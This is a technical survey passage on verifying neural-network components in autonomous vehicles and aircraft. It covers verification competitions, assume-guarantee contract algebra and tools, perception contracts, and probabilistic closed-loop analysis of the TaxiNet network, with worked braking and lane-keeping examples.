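| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
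| VGGNet-16 images | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The overall share falls to 90.9% without safeNLP, whose tiny networks supply almost a third of the problems. The problems are also hand-picked, and the transformer and CIFAR-100 sets leave out properties that basic bound propagation can prove.

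Difficulty depends on more than size. VGGNet-16 is roughly 2,000 times as large as the transformers, but some of its properties are easier to verify because they allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units fixed as active or inactive. For the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

The verifiers can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 incorrect answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other tool. But the benchmark's creators had removed most properties with counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude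 Code. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

The 2026 edition had 24 main-track benchmarks. The 2025 edition was smaller, with eight teams and 16 main-track benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Comparing the overall shares would therefore reveal little about progress.

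### Bounds that widen with time

VNN-COMP mostly tests a single pass through a network. For a vehicle, a verifier has to follow the closed loop for thousands of steps.

Suppose a controller aims for a gap of 11 m and corrects half the error at each step, so that a gap *d* becomes *d* − 0.5(*d* − 11). If the gap starts between 10 and 12 m, it lies between 10.5 and 11.5 m after one step. A tool that bounds the two terms separately puts *d* between 10 and 12 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, and subtracting gives a gap between 9.5 and 12.5 m. This range includes cases where a car that is already too close moves closer, which this controller never causes. After ten steps, the computed range is 115 m wide, while the true range is 2 mm wide.

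Tools reduce this error by keeping the correction as a function of the gap, so that the two terms largely cancel. CROWN-Reach does this by combining linear bounds on the network with polynomials that describe the physical state. Approximating curved functions still leaves a small error at every step, and later steps can magnify it.

The shape used to enclose the set also causes widening. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains it has sides 1.41 times as long. If that larger square is then turned and enclosed in the same way, and so on for ten turns in total, the sides become 32 times as long as the original's, even though the true set has only rotated.

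Both effects limit what the ARCH tools can prove. The 2026 category had 23 problems, counting variants, and at least one tool settled 21 of them, by proof or counterexample. Eight of those are versions of one aircraft problem in which the tools fixed the pilot's choice of acceleration in advance instead of covering every choice. No controller had more than 1,000 neurons. The tools settled essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster on several.

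The two unsettled problems involve a docking spacecraft and a pole balanced on a cart. Simulated spacecraft stayed stable for the full 40 seconds, but the set CORA computed grew until it was useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the requirement, a speed limit that varies with distance. The cart's controller acts 50 times a second for ten seconds, and they suggest that such frequent steps make the analysis more pessimistic. CORA succeeded once the starting range of each of the four variables was cut to 40%, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. A car whose controller acts ten times a second for ten minutes takes 6,000 steps, 12 times as many as the cart.

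The training method can greatly affect how long a controller takes to verify. In a robot-navigation problem, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained on single points and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states.

Engineers can avoid checking a long horizon by using an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true. The stopping-distance inequality above is one, and it covers a braking manoeuvre of any length. Two VNN-COMP benchmarks test conditions of this kind for control systems with two to six variables, and α,β-CROWN decided all 92 problems. But engineers must first find the invariant, and the verifier must check it over a whole region of states instead of a small starting box.

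### From the network to the vehicle

The ARCH controllers receive speeds and distances as numbers, but a camera network receives pixels, so a property of the network alone has to be about images. The usual property is robustness, which means that the label stays the same if every pixel of a given photograph changes by at most 2 levels out of 255. A proof of robustness covers that photograph and those small changes to it, but doesn't establish that the label was right, that the network handles other photographs, or that the car stops in time.

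Small physical movements change images in complicated ways. VNN-COMP's MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN decided 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 10 m/s moves a metre between frames, which is 100,000 times as far.

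Engineers can state a property in metres only if they have a model of how the scene and the camera produce an image. In another benchmark, that model is a generative network that takes a distance and four numbers controlling the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Together they form one network with five inputs, and a verifier can check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of 21 such properties and found counterexamples to 12. The proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce, which are at most 64 by 64 pixels. They don't cover rain or an orange vehicle if the generator never produces images of them.

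In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues tested TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps guide aircraft along taxiways. The network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They consider realistic sensors hard to model, especially under environmental disturbances, and find that network verification generally works only for networks of modest size.

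Engineers can avoid modelling the camera and verifying the network directly by replacing both with a table of how often each estimate occurs in each state, or by writing a contract for perception. Watson and colleagues point out that engineers cannot use a contract to quantify the vehicle's safety when perception fails to meet it.

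## Writing component contracts and checking that they fit

Contracts can spare engineers from exploring every joint state of a large system, because each component may be small enough to analyse separately. But a component often meets its requirements only when the rest of the system constrains its inputs, as Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (2000) point out in *Decomposing refinement proofs using assume-guarantee reasoning*. Engineers must therefore check that the other parts satisfy each component's assumptions. *The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020) traces the algebra for these checks to Negulescu's work on concurrent programs, which Benveniste and colleagues later applied to engineered systems in general.

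### What it means to meet a contract

In the algebra, a property is the set of traces that satisfy it, and a component is the set of traces it allows. Connecting two components leaves only the traces that both allow, so the connected system is the intersection of the two sets.

A component *M* meets the contract (*A*, *G*) if every trace that *M* allows and that satisfies *A* also satisfies *G*:

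*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*, or equivalently *M* ⊆ *G* ∪ ¬*A*,

where ¬*A* is the set of traces that violate *A*. The set *G* ∪ ¬*A* is called the saturated guarantee. For the radar, it contains every trace in which the reading is within 0.1 m of the truth, plus every trace in which the vehicle ahead is narrower than 1.8 m.

The formulas for combining contracts are short when the guarantees are saturated. The table gives these formulas for two contracts, *C*₁ = (*A*₁, *G*₁) and *C*₂ = (*A*₂, *G*₂), as they appear in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023).

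| Relation or operation | Assumption | Guarantee | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement, *C*₁ ≤ *C*₂ | *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ | *G*₁ ⊆ *G*₂ | *C*₁ can replace *C*₂ |
| Composition | (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂) | *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ | The contract of two connected components |
| Conjunction | *A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ | *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ | One component; each guarantee holds whenever its own assumption does |
| Merging | *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ | (*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂) ∪ ¬(*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) | One component; both guarantees hold when both assumptions do |
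| Quotient, *C*₁ / *C*₂ | *A*₁ ∩ *G*₂ | (*G*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*A*₁ ∩ *G*₂) | The weakest contract for the part that *C*₂ lacks to reach *C*₁ |

A new radar that is accurate to 0.05 m for any vehicle at least 0.7 m wide refines the old radar's contract. A radar that is equally accurate but only for vehicles at least 2 m wide does not, because it fails in cases where the old one worked. Composition preserves refinement, so engineers can swap in the better radar without repeating the argument about the whole car.

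The assumption in the composition row includes traces in which a component breaks its own guarantee. Correct components never produce those traces, so the environment does not have to prevent them. This lets one component's guarantee satisfy another's assumption. If the controller assumes an accurate reading and perception guarantees one, the composed contract needs no assumption about readings, only what perception itself assumes, such as dry air.

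Conjunction and merging both combine contracts for a single component. Conjunction is useful when the contracts cover different operating conditions. If a laser sensor is accurate to 0.1 m in dry air and to 1 m in rain, the conjunction covers both kinds of weather, while merging would assume that the air is dry and rainy at once. Merging is useful when separate teams describe separate aspects of a component. If accuracy depends on dry air and timing depends on a supply of at least 11 volts, the merged contract assumes both conditions and guarantees accurate readings on time.

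All these contracts must hold on every trace. Contracts that hold only with a stated probability need different rules for combining them.

### Removing internal variables

Applied directly, the composition formula gives results that are correct but hard to use. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) show this in *Pacti*, which introduces a tool of that name for computing with contracts. In their example, two signal buffers sit in series. The first takes an input *x*, assumes *x* ≤ 2 and guarantees that its output *y* is at most *x*. The second takes *y*, assumes *y* ≤ 1 and guarantees that its output *z* is at most *y*. The formula gives the pair this assumption:

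(*x* ≤ 2 and *y* ≤ 1) or (*x* ≤ 2 and *y* > *x*) or (*y* ≤ 1 and *z* > *y*).

Someone using the pair controls only *x*, so conditions on *y* and *z* are of little use to them. Each further composition would make the formula longer.

The tool has to find the inputs *x* for which the second buffer accepts every *y* that the first might produce. The second buffer accepts *y* only up to 1, and *y* can be anything up to *x*, so *x* must be at most 1. Deleting the conditions on *y* would leave *x* ≤ 2, which is wrong because an input of 2 lets the first buffer output 2, and the second does not accept that. For the guarantee, the tool looks for a consequence that doesn't mention *y*. Since *z* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *x*, that consequence is *z* ≤ *x*. The pair's contract therefore assumes *x* ≤ 1 and guarantees *z* ≤ *x*.

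Eliminating a variable can lose information without making the resulting contract wrong. Composition gives the strictest contract that the connected components are sure to meet, so they also meet any looser one. The quotient gives the loosest contract the missing part can have, so a stricter one also works.

### The braking system in numbers

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. Its brakes take effect 0.5 s after the command and slow it at 6 m/s², and it must stop at least 2 m from the obstacle. The controller checks its distance reading continuously. The distance needed is

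20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) + 2 = 10 + 33.33 + 2 = 45.33 m.

The brake command must therefore come while the obstacle is still at least 45.33 m away. With *T* for the reading that triggers braking and *e* for the largest overestimate, the three contracts are:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A stationary obstacle ahead | Reading ≤ true distance + *e* |
| Controller | Nothing | Full braking as soon as the reading is *T* or less |
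| Vehicle | Dry road, speed at most 20 m/s | Stops within 43.33 m of the command |

The reading and the brake command are internal variables, which can be eliminated in two steps. First, the reading is at most *e* too high, so the command comes when the true distance is at least *T* − *e*, provided that the obstacle came into view at least *T* metres away. Second, the car then stops with at least *T* − *e* − 43.33 m to spare. If the reading can be up to 1 m too high, the trigger has to be at least 46.33 m to meet the 2 m requirement. With a trigger of 50 m, the composed contract guarantees a gap of at least 5.67 m, so it refines the requirement.

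The quotient works in the other direction. If the trigger stays at 50 m, the car keeps its 2 m margin only if 50 − *e* − 43.33 ≥ 2, so engineers who have yet to choose a perception system need one that overestimates distance by at most 4.67 m. The limit covers only overestimates because an underestimate makes the car brake early.

A quotient can also reveal a bad design. On a wet road where the car slows at only 4 m/s², it needs 62 m to stop. If the trigger stays at 50 m, the quotient requires perception to report every obstacle at least 12 m closer than it really is. No accurate sensor could do this, so the engineers should move the trigger.

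The 4.67 m allowance also depends on the controller checking continuously. If it checks ten times a second, it may notice the obstacle up to 2 m late, which reduces the allowance to 2.67 m.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, but Pacti's first version accepted only linear inequalities. For speeds from 0 to 20 m/s, an engineer could replace the braking curve with a straight line above it, allowing 1.67 m for each metre per second. The line matches the curve at 0 and 20 m/s, but at 10 m/s it gives 16.67 m instead of 8.33 m. The resulting contract is safe but makes a slow car brake earlier than it needs to.

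Incer and colleagues used a quotient to calculate how reliably a car's object detector must recognise pedestrians at a crossing. They set a minimum probability that the car would behave safely at each distance, and estimated how the actual probability depended on the detector's success rate. The detector had to recognise pedestrians about 96% of the time at a distance of 1 and 70% at a distance of 5. Engineers can compare a detector's test results with such figures.

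### Contracts that depend on each other

In the braking example, information flows one way, from perception to the brakes. In a closed loop, two components can each rely on the other's guarantee. Suppose one component outputs *x* and another outputs *y*. The first guarantees *x* ≤ 1 if *y* ≤ 1, and the second guarantees *y* ≤ 1 if *x* ≤ 1. A component that copies its input to its output meets either contract. But if both copy instantly, *x* and *y* can both equal 7, so the contracts do not prove that either value stays at or below 1.

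The composed contract assumes that *x* and *y* are not both above 1. The environment controls neither variable, so eliminating them leaves an assumption that no environment can meet. The composed contract therefore guarantees nothing, and the algebra does not produce a false proof here.

A delay makes the argument work. Suppose both values start at or below 1, and each component outputs what it received one step earlier. If both values are at most 1 at one step, they are at most 1 at the next, so by induction both guarantees always hold. A delay in just one component is enough, because at each step its guarantee can be proved first and then used to prove the other.

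The contracts have to state the delay. "*x* ≤ 1 if *y* ≤ 1" is too weak for the induction, but "*x* ≤ 1 at the start, and at each later step if *y* ≤ 1 at every earlier step" is strong enough. Physical loops usually contain such a delay. For example, a brake command changes only later distances. A prediction program and a planning program that use each other's results within the same cycle may have no delay between them.

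Induction over time does not help with guarantees that something will eventually happen. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway, and each guarantees that it will eventually go through if the other does. Both can wait forever without breaking their contracts, because neither guarantee fails at any step. To prevent this, one robot has to guarantee that it will go through regardless of what the other does.

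### Checking a decomposition or computing a contract

Some tools ask engineers for a complete set of contracts and check that they fit. Others calculate a missing contract.

| Tool | Engineers supply | The tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| OCRA | A system contract and a contract for each part, in temporal logic | Whether the parts' contracts together refine the system's |
| AGREE | An architecture model with a contract for each component | Whether the components' contracts establish the system's guarantees |
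| Pacti | Contracts for the known parts | The composed contract, or the contract of a missing part |

With the 50 m trigger, a checking tool could confirm that a perception error of 1 m is acceptable and that 5 m is not. Engineers using such a tool would have to find the 4.67 m limit by trial and error or by hand, whereas Pacti can compute it. However, one checking tool, OCRA, has an extension that searches for weaker assumptions and guarantees that still fit.

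AGREE uses *k*-induction to reason about time, according to Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016). It checks that a guarantee holds for the first *k* steps, and that any *k* consecutive steps in which it holds are followed by another step in which it holds. The 2023 version of Pacti avoids circular arguments by returning an error when two components take inputs from each other and both make assumptions about their inputs.

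### Contracts about time

Linear inequalities cannot express "always" or "eventually". *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti to GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic also common in controller synthesis. A GR(1) contract can state what holds at the start, what always holds, and what happens infinitely often. Its conditions can also refer to a fixed number of steps ahead.

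Eliminating variables is harder here because a variable has a value at every step of an infinite trace. The exact answer may not be expressible in GR(1). Suppose one component guarantees that an internal signal *p* comes on infinitely often, and its neighbour needs *p* and an external signal *s* to be on together infinitely often. If *s* keeps going off, *p* might come on only while *s* is off. The neighbour's requirement is therefore guaranteed only if *s* eventually stays on forever, a condition GR(1) cannot express.

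Narter and colleagues therefore accept approximate answers that err on the safe side. Their method gives each variable a copy for each step in a short window, such as the speed now, one step later and two steps later. It then eliminates the copies with a solver for ordinary finite formulas. The method handles starting conditions, permanent conditions and recurring conditions separately, so it loses information that connects them. It also ignores steps before the window. In one example, the exact answer is a condition that some traces satisfy, but the method returns "false", which no trace satisfies.

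They tested 8,000 random problems for each of two kinds of elimination and found no unsound answers. Excluding trivial problems, the answers were exact 78.6% of the time when the method derived consequences, such as a composed guarantee, but only 35.3% of the time when it derived requirements, such as an assumption about the environment. If the tool's refinement check succeeds, one contract is proven to refine another, but a failure may only mean that the method was too weak to find the proof.

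The run time depends mainly on how many variables the method eliminates and how many steps the window covers. On one family of true/false problems, it rose from 0.06 s with two eliminated variables to 27 s with six, and eliminating eight took more than 600 s. With numerical variables, eliminating up to eight took less than 0.8 s. Recurring conditions add much less time, with an increase from one to eight raising the run time from 0.03 to 0.22 s.

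Spot, which computes the exact answer, showed the opposite pattern. It took 62 s with five recurring conditions and more than 300 s with six, while the new method took at most 0.36 s with up to eight. With seven eliminated variables, however, Spot took 7.8 s and the new method took 137 s.

Narter and colleagues also applied the method to an emergency-braking system with a supervisor that issues speed commands, a vehicle that follows them and a program that predicts the remaining gap. Most of the numbers are illustrative. Pacti eliminated five internal variables, and the composed contract revealed a mismatch that isn't stated in either the supervisor's contract or the vehicle's. When the obstacle is between 15 and 20 m away, the supervisor may order the vehicle to keep moving at less than 2 m/s, but the vehicle doesn't accept commands to move slower than 2 m/s. The composed contract avoids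 the conflict by assuming that the obstacle is never in that range.

On a real road, this assumption would fail regularly. The contracts limit the car to 4.5 m/s when the obstacle is 20 m away, and each time step lasts a second, so a car approaching a parked vehicle cannot skip the 5 m band. Engineers would have to change the supervisor's commands or the vehicle's minimum speed. Pacti found the conflict quickly, computing the composed contract and a quotient for the supervisor in less than a second, but engineers still have to notice that an assumption is unrealistic.

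### An aircraft taxiing to the runway

The contracts for a larger system can form several layers. Pinto, Corso and Schmerling (2023), in *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System*, wrote contracts for an aircraft that drives itself from the gate to the runway. It must follow the centreline, stop before hold-short lines and keep within limits on speed and acceleration. The argument takes three refinement steps:

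1. A route generator and a motion system together refine the contract of the whole taxi system.
2. A trajectory generator and a control loop together refine the contract of the motion system.
3. A trajectory follower, the aircraft's physical response and a state estimator together refine the contract of the control loop.

At each step, the parts' guarantees must together imply the guarantee of the layer above. Each part's assumption must also follow from the system's assumption and the other parts' guarantees.

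Pinto and colleagues split the contracts into two views. One describes the order of events, for example that a new takeoff command arrives only after the aircraft has completed the previous one. They wrote this view in temporal logic for OCRA to check. The other describes the data, for example that a route is an unbroken chain of taxiways, and they used a solver for logical formulas to check it. The solver needed a rule for adding errors. For example, if the estimated position is within 1 m of the aircraft's true position and within 2 m of its planned position, the aircraft is within 3 m of its planned position.

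The number of hold-short lines varies by route, so the proof uses induction over segments of the journey. The aircraft stops at the end of each segment with a bounded position error, and the proof for the next segment assumes that bound. If the control loop works for one segment, it therefore works for any number of them.

These proofs show that the requirements fit together, but they don't show that a real camera or steering system meets its contract. Pinto and colleagues did not formally combine the two views and only arranged the models so that the views would not conflict. They found that modelling even this simplified system took a lot of effort. When a check failed, the solver's output did not resemble the original contracts, so it was hard to tell what to change.

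### Who writes the contracts

Computer scientists have tried to reduce this labour by having programs find the assumptions. Suppose one component satisfies the system's requirement only if its neighbour behaves in a certain way. An algorithm called L\*, which learns a finite-state machine by asking questions about it, can search for a suitable assumption:

1. L\* asks which short sequences of events from the neighbour would keep the first component safe, and builds a small machine that allows them.
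2. A model checker tests whether the first component is safe with everything that this machine allows. If not, L\* tightens the assumption.
3. The model checker tests whether the neighbour always satisfies the assumption. If it does, the proof is complete.
4. If it does not, the checker replays the neighbour's offending sequence on the first component. Either this reveals a real fault, or the assumption was too strict and L\* loosens it.

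Jamieson Cobleigh's thesis, *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning*, presents an algorithm that learns assumptions automatically. Nam and Alur's *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition* also automates the choice of where to divide the system.

In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) tested whether decomposition with learned assumptions beats monolithic analysis. They took a set of systems made of communicating tasks and tried every way of dividing each one into two parts, using two verification tools. Then they added more copies of the repeated tasks to see which approach failed first. Decomposition handled larger systems than monolithic analysis in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger.

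A system of ten tasks can be split in two in 511 ways, so an engineer who picks one split without trying the rest would usually do no better than this study. An assumption also saves work only if it is simpler than the component it replaces, and a learned assumption may not be. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) similarly found in *You assume, we guarantee* that success depended critically on building suitable abstractions.

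The 2008 result shows that dividing a system does not guarantee easier verification, but it applies to finite-state software that a program divided in two. The study did not test contracts that engineers write from knowledge of the design, such as "the reading is at most 1 m too high", which replaces an entire perception system with one inequality. It also did not measure the work that contracts save when a part changes.

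In 2026, several groups had language models write the contracts. *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) reports a test in which three models added contracts to C programs in a single attempt, and a verification tool tried to prove that the programs met them. The success rate was between 83% and 95%. The proofs do not show that the contracts express what the programmer wanted, and a contract that requires almost nothing is easy to prove.

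In *Function Contracts and Beyond*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a proof assistant to check that the code of a C library meets its contracts, while human reviewers judge whether the contracts match the intended requirements. Reviewing a case took an estimated 10 minutes to 8 hours. The guarantee also depends on whether the programs that call the library meet their own obligations.

In *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026), a language model writes each function's contract in plain English, based largely on how other functions use that function, so that a bug in its code is less likely to end up in its contract. The model then reasons through the code, without formal proof, to check whether it meets the contract, and generates tests to confirm suspected bugs. The method found 522 new bugs in systems of up to 143,000 lines that their developers had already tested.

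The tests confirm that these bugs are real, but nothing proves that the remaining code is correct. In a preliminary experiment, a model correctly predicted the output of small functions in 438 of 444 cases. If errors were independent, all 20 predictions in a chain would be correct only about 76% of the time.

The contracts in all three studies cover program functions, whose inputs and outputs the code already names. For a braking system, engineers must first decide which physical conditions, such as the state of the road, to include in the contracts.

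## Contracts and abstractions for learned components

Nobody can define a pedestrian by pixel values, so engineers write a camera network's contract in terms of the physical scene. For the braking system, the contract might assume daylight, dry air and a stationary vehicle 5 to 60 m ahead, and guarantee that the estimated distance exceeds the true distance by at most 1 m. An engineer can test this by placing a vehicle at a known distance, in a simulator or on a track, and comparing that distance with the network's estimate.

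Engineers then need to know how much error the rest of the vehicle can tolerate and how much error the network makes. In their 2018 white paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues first examined the network. They grouped nearby known inputs that had the same correct label, then used a verifier to check whether the network gave that label to every input in the surrounding region. For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, they proved 177 regions safe. The proofs rule out every wrong advisory in 125 of these regions and particular wrong advisories in the other 52. Such a partial proof can be enough, because a car can tolerate a network that mistakes a green light for a yellow one as long as it never mistakes red for green.

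However, each ACAS Xu network takes only five numbers as input, and the region that can be proved safe around a photograph covers very little of what a camera might see. The white paper also left open how to use a set of safe regions to prove that the whole vehicle meets a requirement.

### The weakest assumption

To address this gap, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, analysed everything in the system except the camera and the network, and computed the conditions the network's outputs must meet for the system to be safe. Their example was TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and point no more than 35° away from it.

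In the simplest version, the position is left, centre or right, and so is the heading, which gives nine possible estimates. The controller responds to each estimate by turning left, turning right or going straight. The method has four steps:

1. Check the controller and the aircraft with a perfect network. Any violation is a design fault that better perception could not fix.
2. Allow any of the nine estimates at every step, and find all the sequences that lead to a violation.
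3. Trace each violation back to the last estimate before it, and forbid that estimate at that point.
4. Allow everything else. The result is a finite-state machine that accepts only safe sequences of true states and estimates.

Păsăreanu and colleagues call this machine the weakest assumption because a perception system satisfies it if and only if the complete model is safe. The weakest assumption serves the same purpose as the quotient.

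If the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, only a left turn keeps it safe. Three of the nine possible estimates produce a left turn. One is correct, and the requirement tolerates the other two, "right of centre, pointing straight" and "centred, pointing right". In tests on 11,108 images, TaxiNet got the position right 60.2% of the time in this situation and the heading right 51.6% of the time. If the two errors are independent, as the model of Păsăreanu and colleagues assumes, TaxiNet gets both right only 31% of the time but produces the necessary left turn 74% of the time.

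The relaxed requirement is much easier to meet, but TaxiNet still violates it about one time in four in this situation. Proving that even a better network meets the requirement would be infeasible, so Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using the assumption to train and test the network, and as a monitor that stops the aircraft when the estimates leave the permitted sequences. Their industrial partner also used the extracted conditions to help write requirements for the network.

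A monitor can't observe the aircraft's true position, so it checks a stricter assumption, computed in terms of the estimates alone. With this monitor, the modelled aircraft never broke either safety limit. But the probability that the monitor would stop the aircraft approached 1 as the run grew longer, although more slowly with a more accurate network.

The estimates-only monitor also depends heavily on the model of the aircraft, because it computes the position from the starting point and the commands so far. In the model, an aircraft that starts on the centreline and always goes straight never drifts, so a network that always reports "centred, pointing straight" would satisfy the monitor. On a real taxiway, a crosswind could push the aircraft off the pavement without triggering the monitor.

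The computation never uses the network, so the network's size doesn't matter and retraining it doesn't change the assumption. With nine possible estimates, the assumption had 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. With 303 possible estimates, the assumption had 301 states and the model had 92,709. Computing this larger assumption took 81.5 seconds on a laptop.

### Contracts learned from data

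A perception contract combines a requirement on the network with data about its errors. As *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it, the contract is a map *M* that gives a set of permitted estimates *M*(*x*) for each true state *x*. Engineers choose a set of safe states *R* and a range of operating conditions. The contract then has to satisfy two requirements:

- In those states and conditions, every estimate that the perception system produces lies in *M*(*x*).
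- From any state in *R*, any estimate in *M*(*x*) leads the controller to another state in *R*.

By induction, a vehicle that starts in *R* stays there as long as perception meets the contract.

Suppose a car must stay within 1 m of the centre of its lane. At each step the controller corrects half the estimated offset, so a true offset *x* and an estimate *y* lead to a new offset of *x* − *y*/2. The new offset stays within 1 m if

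2*x* − 2 ≤ *y* ≤ 2*x* + 2.

When the car is at the centre, any estimate between −2 and 2 m is acceptable. When it is 1 m to the right, the acceptable range is 0 to 4 m, so the network may overestimate the offset by up to 3 m but underestimate it by only up to 1 m.

Next, the engineers collect images taken at known offsets and fit a band around the network's estimates. Suppose the error is never more than 0.2 m plus 30% of the true offset. At 1 m the estimates then lie between 0.5 and 1.5 m, well inside the acceptable range. The estimates are also acceptable at every other offset up to 1 m on either side, so the car stays in its lane however long it drives. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, among others, developed this approach and built such contracts from data for camera-based lane keeping.

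If images taken in low sun fall outside the acceptable range, the engineers can remove low sun from the operating conditions and try again. Li, Yang and colleagues automated this refinement in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), using both the data and the safety requirement to decide what to change. They analysed a 6-variable model of an aircraft landing on a runway and a 12-variable model of a drone flying through a series of gates. The resulting contracts list the states and conditions in which the manoeuvre is safe. Their analysis showed that low sun could make it unsafe.

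The two requirements on a perception contract rest on different kinds of evidence. Engineers can prove that the controller stays in *R*, but they learn the network's error band from a finite set of images. If the network's error falls within the band on all of 4,603 fresh, independently drawn images, engineers can be 99% confident that it does so on at least 99.9% of images. At ten images a second, that still allows a breach every 100 seconds on average. The car may well recover from a single bad estimate, but the proof does not cover that case.

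A controller also can't evaluate *M*(*x*) while driving, because it doesn't have access to the true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) therefore learns a map in the other direction, from an estimate to a bound on its error. If the network estimates that an obstacle is 20 m away and the error bound is 3 m, the controller can brake as if the obstacle were 17 m away. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* also inverts a contract to find which true states are consistent with an observation, then applies a risk heuristic. Both methods help the controller allow for perception errors, but only to the extent that the learned bounds are correct.

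### Replacing perception with a table of errors

Perception contracts and weakest assumptions give no failure probability for a network that sometimes breaks them. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated one for TaxiNet. They replaced the camera and the network with confusion matrices, tables that show how often each estimate occurs in each true state. The table for the heading was:

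| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A second table covered five positions across the taxiway. These tables, the controller and a simple model of the aircraft together form a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. The model checker PRISM then computes the probability of a violation within a given number of steps.

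A two-step example shows how the calculation works. An aircraft that is centred and pointing straight should continue straight, but the tables give a 26.6% chance that wrong estimates make it turn right. It is then right of centre and pointing right, with a 3.7% chance of another right turn, which would take it past the 35° limit. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a failure probability of about 1%, and mistaken left turns add almost nothing. Each turn in this coarse model moves the aircraft a whole position sideways, so the figure reflects the model more than a real aircraft.

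Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that looks for patterns of neuron activity associated with large errors. It accepted 82.1% of the images. When the check rejects an image, the aircraft takes another, and the aircraft aborts after ten consecutive rejections. Among accepted images, the network's heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76%. Repeating the two-step calculation with the tables for accepted images gives a failure probability of about 0.4%, down from 1%.

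The model's size depends on the number of possible estimates, not on the size of the network. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to analyse 30 steps. Allowing for sampling error in the tables was much harder. A tool that computes confidence intervals for the final probability could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

### Errors that occur together

The Markov chain draws a new error at every step, independently of earlier errors in the same state. Suppose a camera misses a nearby obstacle in 20 of 1,000 test images, and the car crashes if the camera misses it in two consecutive images. If the errors are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. But glare or an unusual colour that hides the obstacle in one image may also hide it in the next. If the camera always misses the obstacle in both images or neither, the probability is 2%, 50 times as high.

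Both cameras have the same confusion matrix because it counts images one at a time. The crash probability is 0.02 × *q*, where *q* is the chance that a second miss follows the first, and the matrix contains no information about *q*. Collecting more separate images doesn't help estimate it. With 1,000 images, a 99% upper bound on the miss rate is 3.3%. Squaring that bound, which treats misses as independent, gives only 0.11%, and a larger sample would bring the result closer to the wrong answer of 0.04%.

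Assuming independence can also make the system look more dangerous than it is. Suppose the approach lasts for 100 images and any two consecutive misses cause a crash. Independent errors then give a crash probability of 3.8%, while errors shared across the whole approach still give 2%. Because the assumption can either understate or overstate the risk, engineers can't correct for it with a standard safety margin.

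A better model would record whether the camera missed the obstacle in the previous image, and engineers would measure *q* from sequences of images. This takes much more data because only the misses provide information about *q*. If another miss follows in 10 of 20 cases, a 95% confidence interval for *q* runs from 27% to 73%. Engineers can also use separate tables for conditions such as bright and dark. If all the misses occur in the dark and a fifth of approaches are dark, the miss rate in the dark is 10%. If errors are independent within each condition, the crash probability is then 0.2%, five times the original estimate. That is still too low if glare from headlights persists from one image to the next.

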